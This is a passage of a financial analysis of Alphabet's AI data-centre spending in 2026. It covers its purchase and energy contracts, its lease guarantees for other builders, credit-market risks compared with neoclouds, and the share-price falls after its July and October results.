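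Alphabet gets something for the money it spends under these purchase contracts, so they aren't debts in the ordinary sense. Most are for parts and manufacturing capacity for its data centres and TPU systems, and most of those run until about 2030. Customers have promised to buy $568 billion of products and services from Alphabet. But its own purchase contracts grew by $113 billion in three months, and they make it harder for Alphabet to cut spending if demand weakens.

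They also leave Alphabet less room to secure power early and order chips late, since it has already committed large sums to hardware. Its purchase contracts require it to pay $201 billion in the year after June, more than its operations bring in. Its energy contracts last up to 26 years, and under most of them it has to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less.

The guarantees help other companies borrow money to build data centres. Suppose a small company wants to build one and rent it to a start-up. A bank won't lend the money because the start-up may fail. Alphabet promises to cover the rent if that happens, and the bank agrees to lend. If the start-up does fail, Alphabet can use the building itself or find another tenant.

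During a shortage, the guarantees are a cheap way to get data centres built, and Alphabet might be glad of the space. In a slump, it would have to start paying when it had least use for the buildings. The maximum it could owe under guarantees of every kind nearly doubled in the third quarter, from $51.4 billion to $98.5 billion. In June, Alphabet valued its liability on the data-centre guarantees at $815 million, or 1.9% of the most it could owe on them, up from 0.4% at the end of 2025. The newer deals may have different terms, but Alphabet's estimate of the cost has been rising faster than the amount it has guaranteed.

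### What if lenders pull back?

Wood expects the credit market, which is providing a lot of the money, to end the boom. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Analysts expect four hyperscalers to spend $723 billion on capex this year and $993 billion in 2027. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. Alphabet's guarantees are an example, because they would pass a small company's trouble on to Alphabet.

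When lenders pull back, they usually charge more before they refuse to lend. This widens the credit spread, the extra interest a company pays compared with a government. Hyperscalers' spreads had widened slightly by October, according to Wood's quarterly, but that matters little to companies of this size. An extra percentage point on $300 billion of bonds would cost $3 billion a year, less than half a per cent of the four companies' capex.

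A credit freeze would do more harm, but it wouldn't stop Alphabet from building. In the third quarter, its operations brought in cash at a rate of about $169 billion a year. Without selling any new bonds or shares, it could cover more than four-fifths of its 2026 capex from that cash and the rest from its reserves. Finding $300 billion in 2027 would be much harder. A freeze would therefore probably cancel Alphabet's planned increase in spending, and perhaps a bit more, which is much milder than the reset Wood predicts.

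Weaker borrowers would face more risk than Alphabet on an identical data centre. The hypothetical hall whose prices fall by 10% a year returns about 5%, so Alphabet could borrow at 4.8% to build it and roughly break even. Broadcom charges Anthropic 9% for credit on its chips, and a neocloud paying that rate would lose money on the same hall with the same customers. It would also have no advertising business to cover the loss, and if its loans fell due before the hall had paid for itself, it would need a new loan.

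Wood's credit argument is therefore much stronger for neoclouds, and for AI labs whose revenue doesn't yet cover their costs, than for Alphabet. If these companies had to stop building, Alphabet would face less competition, but it would also lose customers and have to honour some of its guarantees.

### What the share price shows

Alphabet's shares fell after each of its last two quarterly reports. In July they lost 6.9%, or 5.7% after adjusting for the wider market, according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*. Revenue had beaten analysts' forecasts by 2.2%, but Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, attributes the fall to negative free cash flow and a higher forecast for capital spending.

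The October fall was bigger. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reports that Class A shares closed at $283.82 on 29 October. Analysts gave different reasons for it. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors thought Cloud had performed as it needed to and "the problem is everything else", especially Search, which analysts had expected to grow by 15%. The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) also mentions the cash burn. Lango thought some investors were reacting to an $8.7 billion paper loss on Alphabet's stakes in other companies, which he called "accounting noise". He was right that the loss had little to do with the business, but the same was true of the previous quarter's far larger paper gains.

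Shares across the sector fell in November. On the 5th, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Another fall on 4 December left the index slightly lower still.

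Wood forecast capital destruction "in market terms", and some has occurred. People who bought Alphabet's Class A shares in June at $355.20 each had lost 20% by the close on 29 October.

But a fall in the share price doesn't show that the data centres have lost their value. Alphabet's market value fell by roughly $500 billion on 29 October. At the end of June, all of its property and equipment, including the data centres it owned, was worth $321 billion in its accounts, and it spent another $51 billion in the third quarter. Even if investors had decided that all of this was worthless, that would explain only part of the fall. They must also have lowered their expectations of Search, or of the return on money Alphabet hasn't spent yet. They may be wrong about either, and the price could recover long before anyone knows what the data centres will earn.

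A lower share price makes the next round of spending more expensive to fund. To raise $50 billion by selling Class A shares, Alphabet would have had to issue about 141 million at June's price, but 176 million at the price on 29 October.
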